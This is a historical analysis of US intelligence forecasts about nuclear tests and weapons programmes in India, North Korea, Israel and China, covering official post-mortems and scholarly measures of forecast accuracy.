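American preparation may not fully explain the calm, since China had also been telling friendly governments to expect a test. The preparation may also have muted criticism. Rusk was disappointed that the world did not condemn the test more strongly, but his own announcement had helped to make it seem ordinary.

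The warning about India led Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, to ask the agencies in July 1972 what an Indian test would mean and what the United States could do about it. In *Indian Nuclear Developments* (1972), finished on 1 September, the agencies repeated that the chances of a test over several years were about even, but called the earlier reports of an imminent test "false alarms" and saw nothing new that would push India towards one soon. The State Department's later edition, *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156*, includes the agencies' view that India's victory over Pakistan had eased the political pressure to go nuclear.

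The study offered little hope of stopping India. It described American influence as "marginal" and warned that an obvious campaign might hasten a test. It suggested quiet talks with India, continued scientific cooperation, and approaches through Britain, Canada, Japan, France and the Soviet Union. It also considered an offer to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions for India, but predicted that India would refuse. If India tested anyway, the options ranged from a mild protest to an international campaign with cuts in aid.

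The penalties could also hurt the United States. If it withheld uranium fuel from two Indian power reactors, India might refuse to pay the $15 million it owed for earlier fuel and the $73 million loan that had financed the plant.

Sisco prepared the deputy secretary of state to present the study to the Senior Review Group, the White House committee that was due to consider it on 4 October. He wanted the group to concentrate on influencing India before it decided whether to test, to seek Moscow's help, and to discuss the problem with Beijing. If India did test, he favoured a public statement of displeasure and an end to any cooperation that could help it build a delivery system. It is unclear whether the group ever met. According to the National Security Archive, the study languished on Kissinger's desk.

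Using it might not have prevented the test. Perkovich dates Gandhi's approval of the final preparations to September, a few weeks before the meeting was due. But the US government would have had 19 months to agree on a response with Canada and Britain and to decide what to tell Pakistan. On the day of the test, Kissinger was in the Middle East negotiating with Israel and Syria, and INR rushed him a cable explaining what had happened and how American and Canadian help had contributed to it.

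## Disputed assessments of North Korea's progress, 1993 to 2006

Before the Chinese and Indian tests, American analysts argued about when a first bomb would explode. They argued for 13 years about whether North Korea already had one. From 2002 they also disagreed about its progress in enriching uranium, and from 2005 about whether it would test. An agency could be right about one of these questions and wrong about another. The explosion of October 2006 resolved only whether North Korea was willing to test.

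### Did North Korea already have a bomb?

For most of the 1980s the CIA was not sure that North Korea wanted a nuclear weapon. In April 1984 it warned policymakers that a reactor under construction at Yongbyon could make significant amounts of weapons-grade plutonium. Four years later it still reported "no evidence" of a weapons effort, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), a history by a retired CIA analyst of foreign nuclear programmes. In December 1991, US intelligence agencies began to describe the weapons programme as a fact.

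Froscher found nothing in the declassified papers to explain the change. He suggests that the experience of Iraq may have contributed. After the Gulf War earlier that year, Iraq's nuclear programme turned out to be much larger than the agencies had estimated, and analysts did not want to repeat the mistake.

The technical evidence was ambiguous. The reactor at Yongbyon resembled one that Britain had built in the 1950s to make both electricity and plutonium. Its fuel had a magnesium-alloy casing that corrodes in storage ponds, so the operators would have had to reprocess it whatever they wanted the plutonium for, though analysts often took the reprocessing plant as a sign that North Korea wanted plutonium for bombs.

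In May 1992 North Korea let IAEA inspectors into Yongbyon and told them that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. The inspectors' samples did not fit this account, and the IAEA suspected that the true amount was larger. American satellite pictures showed what looked like two camouflaged waste sites near the reprocessing plant. Analysing the waste would have helped show how much plutonium the plant had separated. North Korea refused access, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them.

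The agencies completed their first NIE on the North Korean programme that November. They put the chance that North Korea already had a nuclear bomb at "better than even", according to Deseret News' *Dilemma Deepens over N. Korea's Nuclear Status* (1993). They calculated that it could have separated up to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for two bombs under the best conditions. They also had pictures of craters near Yongbyon that were consistent with tests of the conventional explosives for a bomb, but no photograph, intercepted message or informant's report of an actual weapon. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Security Agency and the Energy Department supported the judgement, while INR dissented because it found the data unpersuasive.

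The two sides could have differed only modestly on the evidence. North Korea had a bomb only if it had enough plutonium and had built a working device. An analyst who saw an 80 per cent chance of enough plutonium and, given that, a 70 per cent chance of a working device would put the chance of a bomb at 56 per cent, which is better than even. An analyst who put both chances at 60 per cent would get 36 per cent.

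Foreign analysts disagreed more widely about how much plutonium North Korea had. NRDC's *North Korea's Nuclear Program* reports that the State Department believed it had 6 to 8 kilograms, and the CIA and DIA 8 to 9, while South Korean, Japanese and Russian estimates ran as high as 24. All of them assumed that North Korea had secretly removed fuel from the reactor during a 70-day shutdown in 1989. At 6 to 8 kilograms per bomb, the American estimates would be enough for one bomb, though the State Department's lowest figure might not be enough for any, and 24 kilograms would be enough for three or four. The highest figure is hard to believe, because a full load of fuel would contain that much only after three or four good years of operation. The reactor had started in 1986 and, by North Korea's own account, ran badly at first.

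Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, recalled that Clinton often received directly opposite assessments of North Korea from the CIA and INR on the same day. Three officials who had worked on the problem later complained that the 1993 estimate "shed no light but plenty of heat", because nobody could know whether North Korea had a bomb. The objection is weak, since analysts give odds when they do not know the answer. Still, readers soon repeated the claim without the odds. The Los Angeles Times report *CIA Concludes N. Korea Has A-Bomb, Paper Says* quoted officials who said that the claim rested on estimates of plutonium, not conclusive proof. Dawn's *Unusual US views on N. Korea puzzle* reported that some experts dismissed the analysis as a "back of the envelope" calculation.

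The agencies' own wording also shifted, as Pollack (2003), in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*, pointed out.

| Date | Where the wording appeared | What North Korea was said to have |
|---|---|---|
| November 1993 | Secret NIE | "Better than even" chance of a bomb |
| 1993 to mid-2001 | CIA's public assessments | Enough plutonium for one or possibly two weapons |
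| December 2001 | Public version of an NIE | One, possibly two weapons, as judged "in the mid-1990s" |
| November 2002 | CIA paper for Congress | One or possibly two weapons, as assessed "since the early 1990s" |
| January 2003 | CIA report to Congress | "Probably" enough plutonium for one or two weapons |
| August 2003 | CIA answer to the Senate | One or two simple weapons, with designs already validated |

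The CIA's public statements referred to North Korea's nuclear material for most of the 1990s, and usually to nuclear weapons from 2001. The later wording was closer to the secret 1993 estimate but left out the probability it had given, so a reader in 2002 would have thought the agencies had been certain for a decade.

### The CIA's answer on testing

In written answers sent to the Senate intelligence committee on 18 August 2003, the CIA said that North Korea had made one or two simple fission weapons and had "validated the designs without conducting yield-producing nuclear tests", according to the Arms Control Association's *Intelligence Agencies Clarify North Korea's Nuclear Capabilities*. The CIA added that tests with conventional explosives could validate the designs. The DIA had told the committee in June that North Korea had "one, possibly two" weapons.

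Engineers can check the explosive shell of a plutonium bomb by replacing the plutonium with another heavy metal and measuring how evenly the blast squeezes it. American satellites had detected signs of such experiments in North Korea since the 1980s. These experiments can show that the shell works, but not how well the chain reaction will run. The United States tested its plutonium design before using it, but not its Hiroshima bomb, which used a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another, a simpler method that does not work with plutonium.

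The CIA did not explain how North Korea had validated its designs. Daniel Pinkston, an American specialist quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *CIA Calls N. Korea Nuclear Capable*, thought the North Koreans might have obtained a design that another country, such as Pakistan, had already tested. Cheong Seon Whun, of a government research institute in Seoul, said that countries normally count as nuclear powers only after a successful test, so North Korea was only a potential one. But he thought other governments had to assume that it had weapons unless they could prove otherwise.

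According to the Congressional Research Service, most observers disagreed with the CIA and thought a test was important for a device of this kind. The 2006 test supports their view. If North Korea had already validated a simple design, it is hard to see why its first test produced less than a quarter of the yield it had reportedly announced to China. Some experts suggested that it may have tested a more ambitious design, in which case the result is weak evidence about the older one.

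US agencies disagreed about how many bombs to add to their estimate for the fuel that North Korea said it had reprocessed in 2003. Krypton-85, a radioactive gas, escapes when a plant cuts up and dissolves used fuel, so the United States tried to detect it. The results suggested some reprocessing but were largely inconclusive, according to the Congressional Research Service. In April 2004 the Energy Department was pressing for a higher count of weapons, and the State Department's analysts were the most sceptical, according to The Vindicator's *U.S. to raise estimate of suspected weapons*. Some officials also hoped that a higher count would persuade North Korea's neighbours to support the American position.

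Nobody outside North Korea has shown whether it had a bomb in 1993. The 2006 device probably used plutonium, but that plutonium could have come from the fuel reprocessed in 2003. Later evidence supports the agencies' view that North Korea wanted a bomb. Its leaders asked China to share the secret of the bomb soon after China's test in 1964, according to a history that Froscher cites, and hinted at their interest again in the 1970s. INR's doubt about whether North Korea had a bomb by 1993 remains reasonable.

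### Enriched uranium

American officials had seen scattered signs of North Korean interest in enrichment since the 1980s. In 1999 the Energy Department reported that North Korea was in the first stage of an enrichment programme, with help from Pakistan. Robert Einhorn, who was responsible for non-proliferation at the State Department until 2001, remembered the early evidence as "very, very spotty". It consisted of attempts to buy equipment that had uses besides enrichment.

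In the summer of 2002 the agencies received new information and became more confident. In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials in 2001. It also said that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, possibly as soon as the middle of the decade.

Analysts can estimate the size of a project from its purchases. Richard Garwin, an American physicist and weapons designer, calculated that 1,300 good centrifuges would take three years to make the roughly 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium needed for a simple uranium bomb. He assumed that each did three "separative work units" (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, for a total of 11,700 units, or 195 per kilogram. A more efficient bomb needs about 25 kilograms, so making two a year would take about 9,750 units.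 North Korea would need 3,250 of Garwin's centrifuges for this, or nearly 10,000 if its machines managed only one unit a year each, as one report suggested.

Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in his 2006 memoir that the scientist A. Q. Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. North Korea could have copied these, but it would have had to make thousands more. Bulk purchases of metal and parts were therefore good evidence that it intended to build a large plant, but they could not show that its engineers had assembled the machines or made them work, or where the plant was.

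Officials disagreed about timing. Some told Congress and allied governments that the programme was in its "early stages", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* reports that official estimates of when North Korea might start making uranium for bombs ranged from January 2004 to January 2006. As late as April 2004, the DIA believed that the programme would be operational by the end of that year.

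The United States acted on the intelligence before the agencies had settled these questions. In October 2002 James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, went to Pyongyang and demanded that North Korea dismantle the programme. He did not present specific evidence. North Korean officials denied the charge, then seemed to admit it the next day, though their statements were ambiguous. In November the United States and its partners stopped supplying fuel oil under the Agreed Framework. North Korea restarted its reactor and reprocessed the stored fuel. The dispute over a uranium programme that was at least a year or two from producing a bomb thus ended the freeze on plutonium, which North Korea could use much sooner.

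In June 2004 China's deputy foreign minister, Zhou Wenzhong, told American reporters that Washington had not given China convincing evidence that North Korea had an enrichment programme. China had an interest in doubting the accusation, which made the talks it was hosting with North Korea harder. Some South Korean evidence supported the American claim. A defence ministry official in Seoul said that in 1999 the South Korean military had learned of attempts to import enrichment equipment and had told the United States. Among American critics, Harrison (2005) argued in *Did North Korea Cheat?* that the Bush administration had exaggerated what it knew.

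On 27 February 2007 Senator Jack Reed asked Joseph DeTrani, who coordinated American intelligence on North Korea, whether the evidence had ever shown a uranium programme rather than "aspirations". DeTrani replied that the agencies had judged with high confidence that North Korea was buying what it needed for a production-scale programme. They still believed the programme existed, but "at the mid-confidence level". The agencies used that phrase when analysts interpreted the information in different ways or had not fully corroborated it, according to AFP's *US Now Uncertain About North Korean Uranium Program* (2007).

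DeTrani had expressed high confidence that North Korea had made the purchases and medium confidence that the work had continued, but many people heard this as an admission that the 2002 accusation had been wrong. Days later he issued a statement that all the agencies had "at least moderate confidence" that the effort continued, according to SpaceWar's *Spy Agency Defends Intelligence On North Korea Nuclear Program*. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, said that North Korea had succeeded in buying parts but that Washington did not know how far it had got, the Arms Control Association reported. These statements were more cautious than those of 2002, when officials described a plant under construction.

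The centrifuge hall that North Korea showed Hecker in November 2010 supports the Americans' claims about the programme's existence and scale. If its 2,000 centrifuges each did three units of enrichment work a year, they could make about 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb. His hosts said the plant made fuel for a power reactor, but the same centrifuges can be rearranged to make bomb material.

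The hall does not confirm the CIA's 2002 forecast of a plant by mid-decade, because the North Koreans said they began building it in April 2009, so it cannot be the plant the CIA described. The earlier work that Hecker inferred may have taken place at the site the CIA described, but nobody has established this publicly. The sceptics who doubted the timetable therefore had a better case than those who doubted that the programme existed.

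### Whether and when it would test

In its 2003 answers, the CIA said a test would show the world that North Korea was a nuclear state and might push Washington to negotiate. But a test could also isolate the country further, and the leadership seemed to think that uncertainty about its weapons gave it an advantage. The CIA also believed that North Korea had already validated its designs and so had no technical reason to test. This mistaken belief made a test look less likely.

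The argument that North Korea would rather preserve uncertainty about its weapons than test them became weaker in February 2005, when it announced that it had them. That September the United States threatened financial penalties against banks that dealt with North Korea, and North Korea stayed away from the six-country talks. In July 2006 it launched several missiles despite foreign warnings. Each step gave it less to lose from a test. But after the false alarm of spring 2005, some people were bound to doubt another warning based on activity at the site.

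North Korea's announcement of 3 October 2006 changed expectations within days. American officials thought a test likely by the end of the year, and Shotaro Yachi, the top civil servant in Japan's foreign ministry, said one was possible that weekend. That Sunday was the anniversary of Kim Jong Il's appointment as party leader, which may have encouraged Yachi's guess, much as China's national day had encouraged Whiting's in 1964. On 6 October the United Nations Security Council urged North Korea not to test and warned that the council would act if it did. China joined in the warning, since such statements need the agreement of all 15 members. North Korea tested on Monday 9 October, one day after the weekend Yachi had named.

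Foreign governments could do little with a few days' warning, and the Security Council's statement had no visible effect.

Nobody publicly foresaw the small yield. North Korea had reportedly told Russian officials to expect 5 to 15 kilotons, more than it told the Chinese. Other countries' first tests had ranged from 9 to 60 kilotons, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a forecaster who relied on that record would have expected a working device. A better forecast would have required knowledge of North Korea's design and manufacturing quality, and the agencies had no reliable information about either.

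### The charge of weak analysis, and the shadow of Iraq

Three days after the test, The Washington Times reported that unnamed Bush administration officials blamed the intelligence agencies. The officials had read an NIE from earlier that year and at least two other secret reports. They said analysts had doubted whether North Korea could carry out an underground test or make a militarily useful bomb, and had until recently treated its talk of a test as a bluff. The analysts had also expected North Korea to fire one long-range missile in July, but it fired seven missiles. The officials said the unclear intelligence was one reason President Bush and his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, had not pressed China harder to stop the test, and that the Japanese prime minister, Shinzo Abe, had lacked the evidence to convince China's president that it was imminent.

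Carl Kropf, a spokesman for the director of national intelligence, called the claim that the agencies had not been tracking the issue "absolutely wrong", but the charge was that they had tracked it and misjudged it. Peter Hoekstra, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, gave a better reply when he said that the test had not surprised him, given the intelligence reports he had seen.

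The secret reports are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Hoekstra or the officials described them more fairly. Some of the charges are weak even if the quotations were accurate. Doubts about whether North Korea could make a useful bomb look reasonable after a test that yielded less than a kiloton. The claim about China is weaker still, because North Korea had publicly announced the test on 3 October and China did not need American or Japanese intelligence to take it seriously. The charge about a bluff is the most serious. Analysts had been correct to judge that North Korea was bluffing in 2005, and they may have kept that view too long.

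Hoekstra thought the agencies were "a little bit gun shy" after Iraq and would now attach caveats to everything. In October 2002 they had judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The main nuclear evidence had included Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which most agencies wrongly believed were for centrifuges. The North Korean uranium case also depended on purchases, so analysts had a specific reason to look at it again.

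The newspaper's sources blamed Thomas Fingar, the most senior analyst under the director of national intelligence, who they said had dissented from the Iraq estimate and carried his scepticism over to North Korea. Fingar came from INR, which had correctly dissented on Iraq's nuclear programme. But INR had doubted that North Korea had a bomb since 1993, ten years before the Iraq error came to light, so that error cannot explain all of the caution. Not every agency became cautious, either. The DIA and the Energy Department were still arguing for the more alarming estimates in 2004.

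After underestimating Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, analysts became readier to assume that North Korea was building a bomb. They became less willing to commit themselves after overestimating Iraq's programme in 2002, although neither error was evidence about North Korea. North Korea was probably closer to a working enrichment plant in 2007, when DeTrani gave his careful answer to the Senate, than in 2002, when officials spoke with much more certainty.

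## What official reviews found after missed tests

American officials ordered a review after each of three nuclear surprises: the discovery in 1960 of a reactor Israel had built in secret, and India's tests of 1974 and 1998. The reviewers found many of the same faults each time, so either the agencies ignored the earlier advice or the advice missed the real cause.

### The 1974 post-mortem on India

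On 24 May 1974, six days after India's test, Daniel Graham told the heads of several intelligence agencies that he had asked for an assessment of their performance. Graham was the CIA director's deputy for coordinating the agencies. His staff finished the post-mortem in July, after examining what the agencies had collected and written about India and why none of it had led to a warning. The censors' cuts make the evidence harder to follow than the conclusions.

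According to Richelson, the staff thought the agencies had not made India a high enough priority. The staff also found that the offices "whose combined talents were essential to resolving the problem" communicated poorly with one another.

The Intelligence Community Staff found that analysis and reporting on India's nuclear programme "fell off" in the 20 months before the test, from October 1972. Perkovich dates Gandhi's approval of the final preparations to September 1972, which would mean that coverage declined just as India began to prepare in earnest.

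Low priority may not fully explain the decline. Analysts also write less when they have less to report, and the rumours of early 1972 had died out by January 1974. The National Security Archive suggests that the source close to the prime minister's office may have been an informant whom press leaks later exposed. If so, the agencies lost one of their few sources on Gandhi's circle for reasons unrelated to priority.

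The staff also found that offices seemed to assume the "other guy" was responsible for getting hard evidence of India's intentions. This may help explain why nobody pursued Pinajian's suspicions or asked interpreters to study the film of the desert.

The agencies had concentrated more on India's capabilities than on its intentions. They could count reactors and plants, but they needed a source inside the nuclear establishment or among the few people Gandhi consulted to learn what India intended. They already agreed that India could build a device quickly, so more work on capability could add little to the forecast.

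The staff most strongly criticised the special estimate of August 1972, calling it "marred by waffled judgments". They preferred odds of 60–40 to the estimate's "roughly even", but one test cannot show which figure was better. Even if 60 of a hundred comparable forecasts had been followed by tests, that would be barely enough to show that 50 per cent was too low. The staff also chose their figure already knowing that India had tested.

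### What the agencies did with the advice

The staff wanted nuclear proliferation to have "much higher priority". A memorandum of January 1975, which Richelson describes, lists recommendations on five subjects:

- the priority of proliferation
- the importance of human sources
- making sure that interpreters examine the photographs analysts have asked for
- technical analysis, apparently of what human sources report
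- new methods of analysis

The memorandum also lists nine actions the agencies took in response, and censors have removed three more. Graham had meanwhile proposed a committee, under the chairman of the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, to plan how to collect intelligence on the countries most likely to build a bomb next. This was the closest anyone came to addressing the "other guy" problem. None of the five recommendations, at least in Richelson's summary, gave one office the job of judging a country's intentions.

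In August 1974, three months after underestimating India's readiness to test, the agencies produced their first general estimate of nuclear proliferation since the 1960s. They thought it "likely" that India would start a secret programme to make a few weapons, though they were not sure that it had decided to. India made no such decision until the 1980s, so they had overestimated its interest in an arsenal.

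Two years later an internal review found that the 1974 recommendations had had little impact, according to the summary of the Intelligence Community Staff's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Intelligence Community* (1976). The nine actions listed in January 1975 had evidently achieved little. The officials who set priorities for collection and analysis were unsure how much the country's top policymakers cared about proliferation. In a study for the Defense Department, John Deutch, a chemist who later became CIA director, also doubted that the agencies were "adequately focused and tasked" on it.

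The agencies could not easily solve this problem by themselves. They had a limited number of analysts and satellites, so they could give India more attention only by giving something else less. Nixon's White House cared most about Vietnam and US relations with Moscow and Beijing. The 1974 staff wrote that the lack of urgency about India may have "reflected the attitudes of the policymakers".

### The earlier review of Israel's reactor

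The agencies had received a similar criticism 13 years earlier. In October 1957 France agreed to supply Israel with a large reactor suited to making plutonium, and Israel began building it near Dimona in early 1958. The American embassy first heard of the project in late July 1960. By December the agencies had concluded that at least one of the project's main purposes was to make plutonium for weapons, and the U.S. Intelligence Board asked why they had not recognised this sooner.

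The reviewers blamed poor communication and analysis, not a lack of evidence, according to an abstract of the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Postmortem* (1961). The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* recounts that some offices had held information since April 1958 that could have alerted them.

That April, David Ernst Bergmann, the chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor. American analysts assumed he meant a small research reactor that an American company was supplying. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes other missed clues. In June 1959 Norway told an American atomic energy official that it had agreed to sell Israel heavy water, but senior officials did not see the report until December 1960. At about the same time, analysts received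 a report on the Negev site and discounted it because other statements in it were untrue.

Lack of interest among senior officials explains only part of these failures. In March 1958 the State Department told its embassy in Tel Aviv that it had an "urgent" need for information on Israel's nuclear work, which is why the diplomat went to see Bergmann. He came back with a useful remark, but analysts misread it. When the first clear report on Dimona arrived in 1960, however, the agencies gave their request for more information only "Routine collection priority".

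The committee that wrote the review also coordinated atomic intelligence, so it was partly judging its own work. It treated the mistakes as innocent. Others have since suspected that officials sympathetic to Israel held reports back, and a short internal review was a poor way to test that.

The review had no obvious effect on later estimates of Israel. In the CIA's *The Outlook for Israel* (October 1961), the agencies wrote that Israel "may have decided" to start a weapons programme, and had at least decided to put itself in a position to build weapons quickly. This was more cautious than a December 1960 report by the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which stated plainly that Dimona was for weapons and would include a reprocessing plant. In *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, Burr and Cohen (2024) found that every later American report they know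 of treated the reprocessing question as unsettled until the late 1960s.

### India in 1995 and 1998

In late 1995 American agencies detected preparations for a test at Pokhran. The United States protested, and India did not test. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) reports that many observers credit the protest. If they are right, this was a rare case in which a warning let a government stop a test, at least for a time. According to Business Standard, American analysts still thought in January 1996 that India's scientists might be pressing the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, to go ahead.

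The protest may also have shown India what American satellites could see. Two and a half years later, India shared its plans with only a small circle of ministers and officials and worked hard to avoid preparations that satellites would easily detect. According to Clark (2021), the Americans apparently relied mainly on photographs for warning, while India denied them other sources.

India's politicians had been more open than its engineers. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", and took office in March 1998. When American officials raised concerns that spring, Indian leaders indicated that they were reviewing security policy and were unlikely to act hastily. A CIA paper of 13 April hardly mentioned the nuclear question and suggested that a change of policy was not imminent. India tested on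 11 and 13 May.

George Tenet, the CIA director, gave a panel of outside experts, chaired by the retired admiral David Jeremiah, ten days to review the failure. The report is still secret, but Jeremiah described its conclusions at a press conference on 2 June. He said analysts had refused to believe that the BJP would keep its promise. He also found that the agencies collected more pictures than they could examine, which left "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". He recommended that the agencies consult outside specialists more systematically and bring in people to encourage unpopular hypotheses. His other recommendations covered training and staffing, the coordination of different kinds of collection, and how the agencies divided responsibilities and resources.

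Richelson finds the 1974 and 1998 assessments "strikingly similar". Film went unexamined both times, in 1974 because nobody had asked for it and in 1998 because there was too much of it. Best notes that officials find it easier to justify an expensive satellite than the analysts who would study its pictures.

Consulting more outside specialists might not have helped in 1998. Best quotes an article in that spring's *Foreign Affairs* in which Marshall Bouton, a respected scholar of India, thought the new government was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear". The CIA's analysts made the same mistake. Jeremiah's proposal to bring in people who would argue against the prevailing view addressed this problem more directly.

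### Whether priority made the difference

The 1974 staff mainly blamed the low priority given to India. By 1998 nuclear proliferation was one of the American government's highest concerns, and the agencies examined Pokhran regularly, though not constantly, yet India surprised them again. The table compares the cases this way, using rough ratings of attention based on what officials did at the time.

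| Case | American attention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1958–1960 | Mostly low | Discovery about two and a half years after building began |
| China, 1964 | High | Right about the test site, wrong about the bomb material |
| India, 1974 | Low | No warning |
| India, 1995 | High | Agencies saw the preparations and India did not test |
| India, 1998 | High | No warning |
| North Korea, 2005 | High | False alarm |
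| North Korea, 2006 | High | Signs at the site two months before, then a public announcement |

Low attention led to surprise both times, while high attention had mixed results. On China, it produced the pictures of Lop Nur that prompted the warning, but also the mistaken accounts of Baotou and Lanzhou. On North Korea, it produced many pictures of digging that nobody could interpret with confidence.

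More attention seems to help most when a country has left visible evidence, and less when the open question is what a few leaders have decided or when the country knows how it is being watched. India's site was the same in 1995 and 1998, and American interest was high both times, but by 1998 India had become better at hiding its work.

The comparison may also overstate the effect of attention, because governments look hardest at countries they already fear. China was openly hostile and known to want a bomb, while Israel and India had friendlier relations with the West and described their nuclear work as peaceful. American officials probably gave them less attention partly because they expected less trouble, and that expectation would have made analysts slower to believe a warning if one had come.

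There is still good evidence that low priority mattered in 1974. In its warning of January 1972, more than two years before the test, INR blamed the "relatively modest priority" of collection on India, so that judgement was not made in hindsight. But INR did not claim that a greater effort would have overcome Indian concealment, and the events of 1998 give some reason to doubt that it would have.

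### Reviews that start from a failure

People who review a missed test already know what happened, so they can pick out the reports that were right. The 1974 staff cited the Bombay consulate's cable on Pinajian as evidence that the agencies should have considered. Before the test, the same agencies also had reports from apparently reliable sources that India would test in January 1972, but India did not test then. The analysts who ignored the 1959 report on the Negev were following a sensible rule, since a report with several false statements is usually unreliable in its other claims too.

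To judge whether the agencies should have pursued such leads, a reviewer would also need to count the ones that turned out to be wrong. Suppose analysts receive 50 leads as good as Pinajian's in a year, and two are correct. An office that pursues them all equally will spend 96 per cent of its effort on false ones. That may be worth doing to catch a nuclear test, but a reviewer who looks only at the two correct leads cannot work out how much effort it takes.

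The same difficulty affects the criticism of analysts' assumptions. Best thinks that analysts tend to play down actions that seem irrational or self-defeating to them, and he doubts that outside experts can fully correct this. The tendency is real. INR expected concern for foreign aid to hold India back, and in 2005 the CIA expected concern about China to restrain North Korea. But the CIA was right about North Korea that year, and the test did not come for another 17 months. An analyst who predicted an Indian test every year from 1975 would have been wrong 23 times before 1998.

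## How often proliferation forecasts have been right

Three countries are too few to show how often forecasters succeed, and a single forecast shows even less. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) gives the example of a general who says he has a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky. The usual test is to collect many such forecasts and see whether about 70 per cent came true. Friedman (2013) reported in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* that American intelligence agencies had never done this systematically with their own estimates. A few scholars have tried it with forecasts of nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries.

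### 199 American judgements

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2022) used American estimates from seven different years between 1957 and 1966 of which countries might seek nuclear weapons. He gave each statement about a country's intentions a probability based on its wording, then checked the statements against a list, compiled by two other political scientists, of which countries pursued the bomb and when. A statement counted as correct if it put the odds of an event above 50 per cent and the event happened within the period covered, usually ten years, or if it put the odds below 50 per cent and the event did not happen.

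Miller left out 54 statements that were too vague to check because they used words like "could" or "possibly". Close to 80 per cent of the remaining 199 were correct. Accuracy varied widely by year, according to his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*. The agencies were right in 38.9 per cent of 18 judgements in 1957, 56 per cent of 25 in 1958 and 91.7 per cent of 36 in 1960, and in more than 80 per cent in both 1961 and 1963. When Miller used a different scholar's list of nuclear programmes, overall accuracy fell only slightly, to 75.3 per cent.

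The agencies were right in 13 of 15 judgements on China (86.7 per cent) and 15 of 18 on India (83.3 per cent). With so few judgements, the true rate for either country could be anywhere from about 60 to 95 per cent, even if the judgements were independent. The uncertainty is greater than that because the agencies reassessed the same countries every year or two and often repeated their earlier view.

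Miller's percentages can be turned back into counts, which show where the improvement came from.

| Prediction and result | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Country would seek the bomb, and did | 14 | 43 |
| Country would seek the bomb, but did not (false alarm) | 18 | 8 |
| Country would not seek the bomb, and did not | 7 | 92 |
| Country would not seek the bomb, but did (miss) | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 43 | 156 |

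False alarms fell from 42 to 5 per cent of all judgements, while misses hardly changed, going from 9 to 8 per cent. In the 1950s the agencies had wrongly expected, at least twice for each country, that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany would seek nuclear weapons. Moeed Yusuf, who surveyed public and private forecasts since the start of the Cold War for Brookings, found that forecasters later corrected many of their mistakes, but only after the mistakes had made a lasting impression on American policy.

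On these counts, someone who always predicted that a country would not seek the bomb would have been right 58 per cent of the time in 1957–58 and 64 per cent in 1960–66. The agencies were right 49 per cent of the time in the first period and 87 per cent in the second, so their forecasts were worse than this baseline at first and much better later.

### The Brier score

The share of correct forecasts treats odds of 51 per cent and 99 per cent as the same prediction, but the Brier score takes the difference into account. It is the average, over many forecasts, of the squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. For the August 1964 estimate of China's test, the squared gap was 0.49.

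Suppose two analysts each assess four countries, one of which later seeks the bomb. A gives that country a 90 per cent chance and the other three 20 per cent. B gives it 60 per cent and the others 40 per cent. Under the 50 per cent rule, both are right about all four countries. But A's Brier score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) ÷ 4, or about 0.03, while B's is 0.16. Someone who knew only that about one country in four seeks the bomb, and gave every country 25 per cent, would score about 0.19, so B's study of the individual countries added little.

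On Miller's raw figures, the American agencies had a Brier score of about 0.38 for 1957–58 and 0.12 for 1960–66. Lower scores are better, and answering "50 per cent" every time would score 0.25. The agencies did badly in the 1950s partly because they were overconfident. Of the 14 statements from those years that Miller treated as certain, only six proved true, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s.

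### Why the forecasts improved

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. He cites a "validity study" that the CIA wrote in 1960 on its 1958 proliferation estimate. He also found that accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points for countries the agencies had identified as intelligence targets in 1958. For other countries it rose by about 14 points, a change small enough to be chance.

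Miller tested several other explanations for the jump in accuracy. President Kennedy cared more about proliferation than Eisenhower had, but accuracy had already jumped in 1960, before Kennedy took office. The treaty limiting nuclear tests came three years after the jump. Corona satellites began flying at about the right time, but they photographed the nuclear programmes of countries such as China, India and Israel, while the forecasts improved mainly for Western Europe, Canada and Japan. Turnover on the board that supervised the estimates doesn't explain the jump either. Eight of the 13 members who had served in 1957 were still there in 1958, and eight were still there in 1960, when accuracy was far higher. Miller admits that the more junior analysts may have mattered more, but he had no records of them.

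The agencies' record may also have improved partly because they predicted "no" more often. About three-quarters of their judgements in 1957–58 were that a country would seek the bomb, against a third in the 1960s. But the share of "yes" predictions that proved correct also rose, from 44 to 84 per cent, so the shift towards "no" cannot explain all of the improvement.

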